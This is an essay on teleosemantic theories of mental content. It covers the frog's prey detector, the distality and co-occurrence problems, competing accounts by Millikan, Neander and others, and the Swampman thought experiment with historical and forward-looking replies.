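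Most of the debate has been about what a neural state in a frog's visual system represents. The state occurs when something small, dark and moving crosses the frog's field of view, and the frog shoots out its tongue. The small dark things are usually flies, so this is how the frog gets fed.

One difficulty is that the state has a chain of causes. A fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image causes the neural state. The state correlates with the retinal image at least as reliably as with the fly, and the ancestors of today's frogs had to respond to retinal images to catch anything. Philosophers call the problem of determining which of these causes the state represents the *distality problem*. It also arises for people. Someone who sees a chair across the room and walks over to sit on it represents a solid object at a distance, not a pattern of light.

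The other difficulty remains even if we know that the state represents the thing at the far end of the chain. That thing is a fly, small and dark, and food. These properties nearly always occur together in the frog's surroundings, so the state correlates with all of them. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (2021), Artiga calls the distality problem "horizontal" indeterminacy and this *co-occurrence problem* "vertical" indeterminacy, and shows that a theory can solve either one without solving the other.

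The bacterium fits neither heading neatly. DeLancey points out in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* that the magnetic field turns the bacterium's magnets and oxygen does not. So the oxygen-poor sediment, unlike the fly in the frog's case, is not a remote cause of the bacterium's state, and just happens to lie in the direction the magnets point.

A good theory has to do more than remove indeterminacy. Karen Neander joked that a theory on which every mental state means that today is Tuesday would give each state exactly one content. The contents also have to be roughly those that scientists and ordinary observers would accept, even though they disagree about the frog.

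### Why the training record cannot decide

In the case of the bird that learned to peck at red pellets, an internal state C gained control of pecking because pecking paid when C occurred. Let F be the condition that a red pellet is in view, and let G be any other condition that held on exactly the same training trials, such as there being something nourishing in view. If a correct peck earns a and a mistaken one costs b, the average reward for pecking when C occurs is

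P(F | C) a − (1 − P(F | C)) b = P(G | C) a − (1 − P(G | C)) b,

because P(F | C) and P(G | C) are the same number. In fact, it isn't only the averages that agree. The rewards were the same events whether we sort the trials by F or by G, so the link between C and pecking grew in exactly the same way. More training of the same kind would not help. An artificial agent has an equally ambiguous record if its intended goal coincided with something else throughout training.

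Perfect coincidence isn't even necessary. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* (2013), imagines a creature called Democritus with a brain mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and makes Democritus grab the thing and eat it. Most of these things are peaches. Suppose that Democritus meets fifty of them, of which forty are peaches worth +1 each and ten are something else, worth −1 each. If the mechanism indicates peaches, it has produced forty correct responses and ten false alarms:

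40 × 1 + 10 × (−1) = 30.

If it indicates orange round things, it has produced fifty correct responses and no false alarms, and each response was worth 0.6 on average:

50 × 0.6 = 30.

The total is the same under both descriptions, as Martínez proves for the general case. The descriptions differ on whether Democritus made ten mistakes, but selection depends on the total, so it cannot determine which description is right. Martínez uses the weaker notion of indication here, on which a state indicates whatever it makes more probable, other than by chance.

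Colour and nourishment did different jobs, since the colour set off the state and the nourishment made the thing worth grabbing. But selection needed both, so we still have two causes to choose between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Neander's example of antelopes. A change in their haemoglobin increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where the richer summer pasture improved their health and so their chances of reproducing. Each of these effects helped to spread the new haemoglobin, so each has some claim to be its function.

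### Learning new routes to the same thing

Dretske's 1986 answer was about distance. He first considered giving the bacterium a second way of finding oxygen-poor water, such as a sensor for dim light. This doesn't help, because its state could then have the function of indicating *magnetic north or reduced light*, and more sensors would only add to the list.

Dretske then imagined a creature that can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant condition. The list of nearby stimuli that trigger its state is open-ended and changes over time, while the distant condition stays the same. He concluded that the state's function is to indicate the distant condition, because there is no fixed list of stimuli that it could have the function of indicating.

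Critics dispute this with some reason. At any moment the creature has learned only a limited number of routes, so one could say that its state represents only those routes now and will represent more once it learns them. Still, the proposal fits some animals well. If a dog learns to recognise its owner's return by the sound of the car, then by the key in the lock, and responds to both in the same way, the most useful explanation of its response includes the owner.

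This proposal does not solve the co-occurrence problem. Suppose a frog could learn to find flies by their buzzing as well as by sight. The buzzing would lead it to things that are both flies and food, just as the dark specks did. And if a frog's detector is fixed at birth, its state has no determinate content on this proposal.

### What the user of the state needs

Millikan starts from what happens after the state occurs. On her theory, a representation stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which uses it, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. For example, when a beaver (the producer) senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers (the consumers) dive for cover.

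The slap belongs to a family of possible signals that differ in time and place, each corresponding to danger at its own time and place. Millikan calls such a correspondence a *mapping rule*. Honeybees use a richer rule, in which the direction and length of a run in a bee's dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, so a longer run stands for nectar farther away. Mapping rules let a system of signals represent situations that have never come up before.

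Millikan determines a signal's content by asking how consumers of this kind succeeded on the past occasions that explain why they still exist. She calls these historical conditions of success "Normal", capitalizing the word because the conditions need not be common. The content is whatever the signals had to correspond to for the consumers to succeed in that way.

In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the machinery that aims and fires the tongue. This machinery exists because it got food into earlier frogs, which it could do only when there was food where the tongue landed. So the state represents that there is *frog food* there, at that time. This solves the distality problem, because the state represents the food that fed those frogs rather than the light on the retina, which did not. DeLancey applies the same reasoning to the bacterium, whose magnets are useful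 because they take it away from oxygen, so it makes a mistake when it follows the bar magnet.

But a successful catch needed gravity and oxygen as well as food. Some interpreters of Millikan exclude these because they are present whether or not the state occurs, and the content should include only conditions specific to the state. Neander raised a harder case. The food also had to be free of infection, and there had to be no crow nearby to eat the frog, but it is absurd to suppose that a frog represents *uninfected food with no crow nearby*.

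Millikan replies that the producer must also have the function of making states that correspond to the content. A visual system can have this function only if it is sensitive to signs of the condition, and a frog's eyes receive no signs of infection. She gives the same answer about male hoverflies, which dart after passing shadows of the right shape and speed and sometimes reach a female. The male gets no sign of whether the female is fertile, so fertility is not part of the content.

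Martínez answers that the male's state does carry information about fertility. Suppose that a tenth of the things flying past are female hoverflies, and that four in five females are fertile. Fertile females are then 8% of passing things. If the detector fires for every female and for a tenth of everything else, it fires for 19% of passing things. When it fires, the probability that the passing thing is a fertile female rises from 0.08 to 0.08 / 0.19, or about 0.42. The probability rises even though the detector cannot tell a fertile female from an infertile one.

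Millikan had a test meant to prevent this. It excludes *fertile* from the content because, once we know that the passing thing is a female, the detector's firing doesn't make it any more likely that she is fertile. But it also excludes *female*, because once we know that the shadow has the right shape and speed, the firing doesn't make it any more likely that the shadow belongs to a female. The male would then represent only shadows. Martínez reports that Millikan suggested accepting *fertile female* as the content and stopping there. Martínez sees no reason to stop, because most fertile females also survive long enough to reproduce, so the state carries information about that too.

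According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan rejects the common reading on which only the consumer matters, and her later work gives the producer a larger role. In the abstract of her 2024 article *Teleosemantics and the frogs*, she complains that the enormous literature on the frog has left a distorted picture of teleosemantics.

### The kimu and the snorf

Paul Pietroski made up a story in 1992 to show that Millikan's theory can give the wrong explanation of what an animal does. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. The kimu with the mutation enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them.

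Pietroski says that B represents red and that the kimu climb because they want to see something red. On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf, because climbing benefited the kimu only when B corresponded to that absence. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one at close range. If somebody plants a red flag in the middle of a group of snorf, the kimu will go and join them.

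Millikan accepts that B means roughly *fewer snorf this way*. She replies that we must distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. A tortoise cannot see that a plant is nutritious, but she thinks it can still represent *chow this way*. Carolyn Price also defends this verdict, arguing that contents should make behaviour reasonable. Avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red.

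It is a better reason, but wanting to see red is reason enough, just as wanting to see a sunrise is reason enough for people to get up early. More importantly, Price's defence explains why climbing was good for the kimu, but not where a particular kimu will go next. To predict that, we need to know that it is looking for red, and *no snorf* gives the wrong prediction as soon as the flag goes up. A defender of Millikan can say that the kimu walks towards the snorf by mistake, but will still have to mention red to explain why it makes this mistake and not some other.

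### What the state responds to

Neander's theory gives red as the content, because it starts from what sets the state off. A visual system has a *response function* if selection favoured it for being caused by one thing to do another, for instance for being caused by red to go into a certain state. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that earlier systems actually had. Neander's definition, restated from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has two clauses. A sensory state R, in a sensory system S, has the content that C is present, and not that some nearer cause is present, if:

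1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection favoured S for producing R in response to C and also to the nearer cause, it favoured the response to the nearer cause because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The visual systems of earlier frogs responded to small, dark, moving things, not to nourishment as such, since a fly and a pellet that looked like one would have affected them in the same way. By clause 1, the frog's state therefore does not represent food. Clause 1 allows that the state represents an image on the retina, but clause 2 rules this out, because responding to the image was a means of responding to the thing in front of the frog, not the reverse. The state therefore represents that something small, dark and moving is there.

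On this view the frog can still be wrong, though people used to object that it couldn't. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Its state then misrepresents, because it is responding to something that isn't small, dark and moving. Infections and crows aren't a problem for this view either, because no frog's eyes ever responded to them.

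The contents that Neander's theory assigns fit the sciences that explain how perception works. A standard principle in vision research is that the brain represents an object's surface features before the deeper properties that matter for survival. On Millikan's theory, a simple animal might represent only the deeper property. Schulte argues in *How Frogs See the World* that we should test theories of content against the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour rather than intuitions about frogs. He and Neander think Millikan's theory does badly on that test.

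The distality clause has attracted most of the criticism. Price and Artiga have questioned whether it is consistent with Neander's basic idea. There does seem to be some tension, because clause 1 concerns only what causes the state, while clause 2 depends on which response was for the sake of which, and considerations of that kind led Millikan to conclude that the state represents food. Schulte argues that the clause is consistent with Neander's idea but thinks it gives the wrong contents in some imaginary cases and probably in some real ones, such as smell.

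His revision relies on *perceptual constancies*. A white shirt looks white in sunlight and in shade, although the light that reaches the eye is very different. The visual system keeps track of the shirt rather than the light, which suggests that it represents the shirt's colour. This resembles Dretske's idea that a system can detect one condition by many routes, except that the perceptual system doesn't have to learn to use them. In a forthcoming paper (abstract on PhilArchive), Lance Balthazar argues that colour itself is a problem for the revision, because of how light-related properties interact in stimulating the visual system.

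Others object to the requirement that a state's content be able to cause it. Todd Ganson points out that we can judge distance from cues that correlate with it but aren't caused by it. E. J. Green argues that, under this requirement, a visual state that seems to represent an object's motion would represent only the object's presence in one place and then in the next. People also think about tomorrow, which can't cause their thoughts about it. Neander offers the theory only for sensory states, so this last example doesn't refute it, but it does mean that most of what people think about needs another account.

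### The job of one component

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, also starts from the consumer, but tries to limit how far along the chain of benefits we look. If a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. In Papineau's example, vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They look up when they hear the eagle call, which is the right thing to do if there is an eagle. The call means *eagle* even if most calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes, because looking up brings no benefit on those occasions.

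What R represents now depends on E. If E were always survival and reproduction, R would represent whatever is good for survival, and the problem with the infection and crow examples would return. Papineau therefore uses Neander's idea of a *specific function*, which is a component's most immediate effect at the level of analysis where we treat the component as a single unit. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. The heart also helps to deliver oxygen, but if the lungs fail and no oxygen arrives, it has still performed its specific function. Similarly, Papineau says, a desire for water has performed its specific function once the water is in the body, even if the stomach cannot use it.

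What the frog's state represents depends on where the job of its prey-catching system ends. If that job ends when there is food in the stomach, the state represents food. But when the frog swallows a pellet, the tongue doesn't seem to be at fault, since it hit its target and brought it in, exactly as it does with a fly. If the job ends with the catch, the state represents only that there is something catchable at that spot, which is close to Neander's answer. Papineau's method clearly excludes *something that will increase the frog's fitness*. How much more it excludes depends on how we divide the frog into parts, and Schulte has questioned whether it removes the indeterminacy completely. Papineau once doubted that a creature without beliefs and desires has determinate contents, but he dropped this view in 2016.

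| Account | What the frog's state represents | Is it a mistake to snap at a pellet? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, 1986 | Nothing determinate, unless the frog can keep learning new cues | No definite answer | Excludes innate perception |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes | Contents may become too specific |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No | Covers only sensory states |
| Papineau | Whatever lets the prey-catching system do its own job | Depends on where that job ends | Needs a principled way of dividing the frog into components |

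### What holds the properties together

Nobody in the table says that the frog represents flies, which is what most people would say first. Martínez thinks it was a mistake to look for a single property on the list. A mechanism like the one in Democritus could evolve only because a property it could detect, being orange and round, kept occurring with a useful one, being nutritious. These properties kept occurring together because peaches grow into trees that produce more peaches.

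The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some underlying process keeps together. Martínez uses this idea to determine what a state represents. We list all the properties that the mechanism could have the function of indicating, find the process that keeps them together, and take the smallest cluster that this process maintains and that includes them all. Without the restriction to the smallest cluster, a large enough ecological process might make Democritus represent the whole planet. The content should be *peach* for Democritus and *fly* for the frog.

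Artiga likes the strategy but finds two faults in it. First, the properties that the mechanism could indicate include patterns of light on the retina, and the procedure doesn't remove them, so the cluster may be a strange mixture of the fly's properties and patterns of light. Second, some things that animals seem to represent, such as redness, may not be clusters.

In his own solution, he first asks, as Millikan does, what the consumer needed, which rules out the light patterns. He then follows Martínez in saying that the state represents the remaining property that best explains why the others occur together. Dragonflies, for example, have neurons that fire only when a target of a certain size moves in a certain direction, and the chase that follows ends in a catch about 95% of the time. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the neurons would represent mosquitoes, because being a mosquito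 would explain why the target is small, flies and is nutritious, while being small wouldn't explain why it flies or is nutritious. By the same reasoning, honeybees that collect liquid to cool their hives represent water, because being water explains why the liquid flows, evaporates and cools.

Dragonflies eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects as well as mosquitoes, and none of these explains the presence of the others. Artiga accepts that the content is then *a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper*, and so on, and suggests that "bug" is a good enough translation. It is odd that the content is a disjunction again, though this one includes only things that fed earlier dragonflies. The view has another problem. Suppose that a frog whose ancestors lived entirely on flies catches a small dark beetle that nourishes it just as well. If its state means *fly*, the frog has made a mistake,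 even though it saw the beetle clearly and got a meal. Millikan and Neander would both say that the frog was right.

### Living with more than one content

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, asks whether the frog's state needs a single content. He divides a successful catch into eight steps, from a dark speck crossing the field of view to the digestion of an insect that helps the frog survive and reproduce. A later episode can resemble past successes in more or fewer of these respects. If the speck is a pellet, the frog has repeated only part of the pattern. Bergman proposes that each respect gives the state a content of its own, so that the state represents both a passing speck and a passing insect.

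He argues that such a state can still do the three things we want content to do. It can be wrong, because each content sets its own standard, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is right by the *speck* standard but wrong by the *insect* one. It also carries information about both conditions, and its contents make sense of what the frog does. *Speck* better captures what the state carries information about, while *insect* makes the snap look more sensible. Since a speck can also be an insect, the two contents don't contradict each other.

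This would explain why people have argued about the frog for decades without settling the matter. A biologist asking why frogs with this reflex left more offspring has reason to talk about insects or food, while a neuroscientist asking how the visual system sorts its input has reason to talk about specks. Bergman, borrowing from Egan, suggests that each picks the content that suits the question, but unlike Egan he thinks there is an objective set of contents to pick from.

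The proposal also has drawbacks. Philosophers usually take truth to be all or nothing, so Bergman has to separate being correct from being true. On his version of the theory, the contents of the frog's state also include *there is an image on my retina*, which hardly anyone would accept. He leaves open whether to accept this or adopt a stricter theory. Bergman (2021) had supported his view in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* by comparing it to the vagueness of a word like "tall", but he has since withdrawn the comparison. The frog's state clearly meets the conditions for having several contents, whereas with "tall" it is unclear whether any precise height meets the condition.

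A frog's state may have several contents, but that is much harder to accept for a person's belief. If the woman who goes to the fridge for food finds a plastic sandwich there, she has made a mistake, and we would not say that she was partly right because it looked like food. Bergman agrees that beliefs have determinate contents, apart from vagueness, and expects teleosemantics to be able to explain this. Martínez is less hopeful. He has argued that nothing in the history of our beliefs fixes the content of an unusual one, such as the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano during its eruption, because no past success with food involved anything like it. Bergman puts off a full reply. But the woman can touch and smell the sandwich to check whether it is food, and put it back if it isn't, while the frog's reflex includes no such checks.

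## Does content have to depend on the past?

Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules form an exact duplicate of the woman who went to the fridge. The duplicate climbs out, finds a house, opens the fridge and says that she is hungry. She behaves as the original would because her brain is arranged the same way. But she has no ancestors and has learned nothing. If states get their content from what selection or learning favoured them for, nothing in her head is about food, so she neither believes that there is food in the fridge nor wants any.

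Donald Davidson introduced this case in 1987, with himself as the original, and philosophers call the duplicate *Swampman*. Christopher Boorse had used a similar one in 1976, remarking that if the lion species turned out to have sprung into existence by chance, we would not give up all our claims about the functions of lions' parts. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls Swampman by far the scariest threat to theories that base content on history. As an argument against them, it goes like this:

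1. On these theories, a creature with no history of selection or learning has no states with content.
2. Swampman has no such history.
3. Swampman has beliefs and desires, which are states with content.
4. So these theories are false.

### Hearts, gauges and models

Davidson himself did not accept step 3, and many defenders of teleosemantics reject it too. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, illustrates their reason with a heart attack. Suppose Lalor has one just as a duplicate of him forms, so both clutch their chests. Lalor's heart is malfunctioning, because selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. Nothing has determined what the similar lump in the duplicate is supposed to do, so it cannot malfunction. Likewise, if the states of the duplicate's visual system are not supposed to correspond to anything, they cannot be mistaken.

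Dretske made the point with an example that Ryder recounts in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*. A whirlwind assembles a perfect duplicate of Dretske's Toyota Tercel, including the fuel gauge. The needle moves with the level of fuel, but nobody put it there to show that level. Dretske concludes that the gauge does not have the function of indicating how much fuel there is, so it does not represent the fuel level and would not be broken if the needle stuck at "full".

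This argument is persuasive for cars, perhaps because everyone agrees that a fuel gauge gets its function from the people who build and read it. Someone who thinks beliefs don't depend on makers or users in this way can accept Dretske's conclusion about the gauge and still hold that Swampman thinks.

Most philosophers agree that Swampman cannot think about Davidson's mother, because he has never met her, even though he would recognise her. Ryder argues that, for the same reason, Swampman cannot think about anything else either. On Ryder's theory, the cerebral cortex builds models of regularities in its surroundings, like a machine that takes a mould of any object and produces a small plastic copy. A copy represents the object that served as its template. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that happens to look like Elvis, the blob does not represent Elvis. On this view, Swampman's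 brain states also match things in the world only by accident, so they do not represent them.

Swampman's states are still very useful. A hiker might find a rock with the same layout as Davidson's house and use it to find the bathroom. Similarly, Swampman's states match the world well enough for us to assign contents to them for convenience, which is why it seems so natural to say that he opened the door because he expected to see his mother. But if one of Davidson's states fits elms and beeches equally well, we can look at which trees shaped it, whereas Swampman's states have no such history. How widely this argument applies depends on Ryder's account of the cortex, and on whether thoughts about red or about edges really need a template in the way that thoughts about one's mother do.

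### Can an imaginary case refute the theory?

Denying that Swampman thinks becomes harder when something important depends on the answer. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagined surgeons who use silicon implants to treat patients who can no longer form certain beliefs. Suppose one implant formed by chance overnight, out of molecules in the laboratory, and a surgeon used it by accident. If the implant restored everything the patient could do before, complaining about its lack of history would be absurd.

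Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, adds a question from a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen. If Swamppeople have no beliefs or plans, would it be all right to kill and eat them? Papineau first thought that they might still be conscious. But most people presumably think cows and pigs are conscious, and eat them anyway. On this ordinary view, killing people is clearly wrong because they have plans, projects and relationships, all of which require states with content.

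Papineau previously said that a powerful theory may overrule a few intuitions. He now accepts the intuition about Swampman but denies that it bears on the theory. Our everyday notion of belief describes a role, roughly that of a state that responds to the facts and, together with desires, guides action. Teleosemantics is a claim about which states fill that role in the actual world, just as chemists discovered that H2O fills the role of the clear, tasteless liquid we drink. Someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would drink some other liquid, XYZ, if it were just as drinkable. This shows that people care about the role, but it is no evidence that the water on Earth is anything other than H2O.

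Papineau concedes that the theory would be false if there were plenty of real Swamppeople, and not just a few exceptions like the molecules of heavy water that chemists can set aside. Copied neural networks do exist, so his reply about Swampman does not settle the questions they raise. Papineau is even willing to say that Swampman has beliefs. Swampman has many if "belief" refers to whatever fills the role in the imagined situation, but none if it always refers to whatever fills the role in our world. He thinks the choice between these readings is a question about how English works, and that the theory does not depend on the answer.

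The reply protects the theory but makes it more modest, since it now explains only what beliefs happen to be in the actual world, not what makes a state a belief wherever it occurs. The comparison with water also fails in an important respect. Knowing that water is H2O helps to explain what water does, because molecular structure has effects, but Papineau admits that a history of selection gives a state no causal powers beyond those of its physical make-up. He answers that we usually know little about those powers and that history is a good guide to them. For example, learning that a spinning wheel was once a bicycle explains many of its quirks. This is a good reason to investigate a state's history as evidence of what the state will do, but it does not show that content consists in that history.

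Historical accounts also fit uneasily with the work of psychologists and neuroscientists, who posit representations freely, as the philosopher Rosa Cao observes in the abstract of a talk. Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, argues that the usual replies miss the point because Swampman illustrates how scientists reason and was never meant as another example of a representing creature. For instance, a neuroscientist who recorded from Swampman's visual system would find cells that respond normally to edges, and would probably describe them in the usual way. A defender can reply that neuroscientists don't check a brain's ancestry because every brain they have studied had one. That is true, but they also wouldn't check if ancestry made no difference to their explanations.

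### How short can a history be?

Lalor keeps the requirement of a history but allows it to be extremely short. He requires that a structure persist for a causal reason, and that this reason give it a function. Evolution provides such reasons over many generations, and learning provides them within a lifetime. Lalor sees no principled reason why a single act could not provide one too.

Suppose Lalor is waving away a fly when his duplicate forms, so the duplicate starts waving too. If there is no fly near the duplicate, its hand soon stops, as Lalor's would. If there is one, the duplicate follows it with its eyes, and feedback keeps the hand moving. Lalor claims that within moments the states that control the duplicate's hand are about the fly. The duplicate acquires other contents one at a time. It needs only a few eye movements to represent the edges of a tree, and it can start to think about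 beeches by asking a passer-by where to find one. But if something moved the duplicate from planet to planet so fast that it never finished looking at anything, its states would be about nothing.

Millikan and Neander would object that learning cannot start without evolved perceptual abilities, so the duplicate could only appear to learn. Lalor calls this chauvinism about evolution, which is partly fair, since feedback affects the duplicate's brain exactly as it affects his own. A more serious worry is that the condition counts too many things as having functions. When a thermostat opens a garage door on a warm afternoon, the warmth keeps its metal strip bent, but this does not give the strip a function. The fly likewise keeps certain nerve cells active. But Lalor needs the fly to explain why the structure itself is still there, and those cells would have survived the first few seconds just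 as well without it.

On the stricter account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018), an effect counts as one of a system's functions, in the relevant sense, only if its past production helps explain why such systems exist, why this one is disposed to produce the effect, or why this organism is still alive. Functions can therefore come from natural selection, learning with feedback, or an organism's contribution to its own survival. Shea calls this a "very modern history", and it is one part of a larger theory of content.

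The duplicate in the kitchen can draw on the last of these sources. Once she has found food and it has kept her alive, getting food becomes one of her functions, and the states that guide her to it can begin to acquire content. Learning may be just as quick, since one experience is sometimes enough to change what an animal does. Her first thoughts would still have no content, which will not satisfy anyone who is sure that she was thinking when she climbed out of the swamp. But it is much easier to accept that she had no thoughts about food for an hour than that she will never have any.

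### Functions without a past

Shea gives two reasons against defining a state's functions as the effects that would help the organism to persist, although this may seem simpler than appealing to history. First, almost anything might help in some circumstances, as it does for the cartoon character Mr Magoo, who blunders through danger and survives by a series of lucky accidents. Second, the past benefits of an effect can explain why a system produces it now, but its future benefits cannot.

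Some philosophers have developed such theories anyway, and Hundertmark discusses two. Timothy Schroeder derives functions from regulation, the process by which a system detects that it is not in a certain state and corrects itself. On his theory, a toad's neural state represents prey if the system that produces it would change the state whenever it failed to match the presence of prey. Bence Nanay holds that a state that guides action represents something if carrying information about it would benefit the organism's fitness. Neither theory makes content depend on the past, so Swampman's states can have content under both.

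Hundertmark's objection concerns the circumstances in which a system would correct its states. If someone is blindfolded, her visual system no longer corrects its states when they fail to match what is in front of her. If we judge by her actual circumstances, Schroeder's theory implies that those states have lost their content. We can avoid this by asking what would happen under standard conditions, with her eyes uncovered and enough light. But something has to make these conditions standard. The most plausible candidate is that selection or design fitted the visual system to them, which would make the theory depend on history after all.

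### What learning would correct

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, appeals to the future in a different way. When we learn to recognise something, we tend to correct our mistakes, and these corrections tend to move us towards recognising a particular thing. Buckner proposes that this is what the state represents. More exactly, suppose that a state N currently indicates a set of features F in an environment E. Its content is the property that N is systematically likely to come to indicate better in E, if it changes at all, through properly functioning error-correction learning.

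Buckner illustrates this with a model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory. The model is a neural network that learns as follows:

1. It receives highly processed information from the senses and predicts what will come next.
2. It compares this prediction with what actually comes.
3. It adjusts its connections to make similar errors less likely.

The network has fewer middle-layer units than inputs, so it cannot memorise every pattern. It has to merge patterns that predict the same things and separate those that predict different things. Over time, its states tend to settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together. In an animal's surroundings, these clusters are often natural kinds.

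If an animal takes a plastic decoy for a duck, it expects quacking and feathers. When they don't appear, it later gives more weight to quacking and less to floating on water. The animal only compares what it expected with what it senses, so it doesn't need to know in advance what the state is about. This answers the charges that the theory is circular and that future corrections would have to influence present ones.

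Buckner's theory explains mistakes made during learning better than Dretske's does. Buckner's three-year-old daughter, who had never been able to tell cats from tigers, called a tiger at the zoo a big kitty. On Buckner's theory, her state already meant *cat*, not *cat or tiger*, because learning was going to make it a better indicator of cats. She was therefore wrong about the tiger.

The theory also suggests experiments. Ravens that are hiding food take precautions when another raven is watching. Sceptics had argued that the ravens respond only to where the other bird's eyes point, without representing that it can see. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner therefore trained ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that they saw an experimenter hide. Later the ravens hid food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They took the same precautions as when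 a bird was watching through a window, though they could see no eyes to follow. Buckner concludes that the ravens represented seeing all along, because they could use a new cue for it, but some sceptics remain unconvinced.

This develops Dretske's 1986 proposal about creatures that can keep learning new cues. The limited number of cues a creature has learned so far matters less here, because content depends on how the creature is disposed to change. A drawback is that a frog that would go on snapping at pellets forever does not represent flies in this sense at all. Properties that always occur together also remain a problem. If everything small, dark and moving in the frog's future is also food, no failed prediction can distinguish the two properties, even for a frog that learns.

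On this view, a state's content depends on its surroundings in an odd way. Two children could have the same brain and the same past, but if one were about to move somewhere with many tigers and few cats, her "kitty" state might be coming to mean *tiger*. Buckner accepts that this could happen, and that a state might also split in two, and considers these good questions for research.

The theory does not make content independent of the past either. Its definition requires that learning function properly, which raises Hundertmark's dilemma again. If evolution determines what is proper, content still depends on history, and if nothing does, a brain injury that will distort someone's learning tomorrow could change what she is thinking about today. The animal's expectations of quacking and feathers also need contents of their own, which Buckner derives from evolution and simpler kinds of learning,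 and Swampman starts with neither. A comment on *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp (Part I)*, a post about interpreting neural networks, makes a similar proposal. It suggests that a "horse" neuron that responds to a cow at night is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, such as a confident expectation of seeing a horse when somebody turns on a light. But that expectation is itself about horses, so its content needs explaining too.

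### Optimised by what?

Abram Demski, who writes about AI safety, defends a version of teleosemantics that doesn't require biology, in which a symbol means what it has been optimised to reflect. This explains why a map is about a city and not the other way round. Each carries information about the other, but somebody adjusted the map to fit the city. Lies are a difficulty for this view, because a liar who says that the sun is green has not tried to make the words fit the sun. Demski answers that society keeps words meaningful by correcting misuse and discouraging lying, and that these efforts give the liar's sentence its meaning.

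Demski was also willing to say that Swampman's thoughts have meaning, since they look well optimised to match the world. A reader, James Diacoumis, objected that nothing had optimised them, and that treating them as if they had been optimised was no longer teleosemantics. Demski replied in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". Something is *historically* optimised if an optimiser produced it, and *structurally* optimised if it has the structure one would predict of an optimised thing. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense.

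There is so much gas in the universe that somewhere, for an instant, its particles probably spell out "1+1=2" by accident. If structure is enough for meaning, this arrangement means that one and one make two, but if history is necessary, neither the gas nor Swampman means anything. Demski regards this as a choice rather than a dilemma. Diacoumis would separate the cases by requiring mechanisms that produce and use the symbol, which Swampman has and the gas lacks. This is sensible, but Diacoumis acknowledges that without a history of selection there may be many possible consumers of the symbol and nothing to determine which one fixes its content.

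*Dialogue on what it means for something to have a function* is an attempt to make the structural idea precise. Ramana Kumar complains that evolution explains how hearts came to have a function, but he wants to know what it means to have one. A heart that formed in a swamp would still pump, and Kumar thinks that pumping would be its function. Steve Petersen shares the intuition about hearts but is less sure about other objects. If he spent decades collecting pieces of driftwood that happened to form a perfect sphere, he would not say that the pieces were supposed to fit together.

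A third participant, identified only as John, proposes a test. Something is well modelled as having been optimised for a goal if its shortest description has the form "whatever best achieves this goal, within these limits", and is much shorter than any description that doesn't mention a goal. John's example is a neural network trained to play Go. Stating the network's layout and training goal should greatly shorten the description of its connection strengths, though some random detail will still have to be listed.

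As a simpler case, suppose the pipes of a watermill have 100 valves, each either open or shut, so that listing their positions takes 100 bits. Someone who already has a plan of the pipes could instead say "the positions that send the most water to the wheel", which might take 30 bits. If one valve is in the wrong position, saying which one takes about 7 more, since 2⁷ = 128. The total is about 37, far less than 100. The valve is wrongly set relative to the short description, so this approach allows for malfunction without mentioning the past. Petersen wants something like this, but he is not sure that it captures what we mean by saying that a heart is *supposed* to pump.

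The test does not determine which goal the valves serve. The description "the positions that turn the wheel fastest" may pick out the same settings and be just as short, much as *fly* and *food* both fit the same frogs. The saving in length also depends on the observer having the plan, though Kumar and Petersen accept a fact that is objective once we specify what the observer already knows.

Suppose that a storm shakes the valves into exactly these positions. The chance of this is one in 2¹⁰⁰, but the short description would then fit perfectly. Whether the positions are "well explained" as optimised depends on what counts as an explanation. If an explanation must correctly describe how the positions came about, they are not, because the storm was not trying to turn the wheel. Swampman's thoughts fail this requirement for the same reason. If an explanation only has to be a short and accurate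 description, the positions are well explained as optimised, and content no longer depends on the past. However, the gas that spells "1+1=2" also meets this weaker requirement.

Demski also suggests a way to let Swampman think while still making content depend on history. Swampman's thoughts may mean nothing when they first appear, but his brain soon starts to adjust them to fit what he sees, and so becomes the optimiser they lacked. The gas disperses before anything like this can happen. Demski's suggestion is close to Lalor's position, with the advantage that the brain changes the thoughts rather than merely keeping them going. If Swampman first says that the swamp smells terrible, his words mean nothing, but if he sniffs, looks around and says it again, he may well be talking about the swamp.

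## How can a detector represent a state of affairs that does not exist yet?

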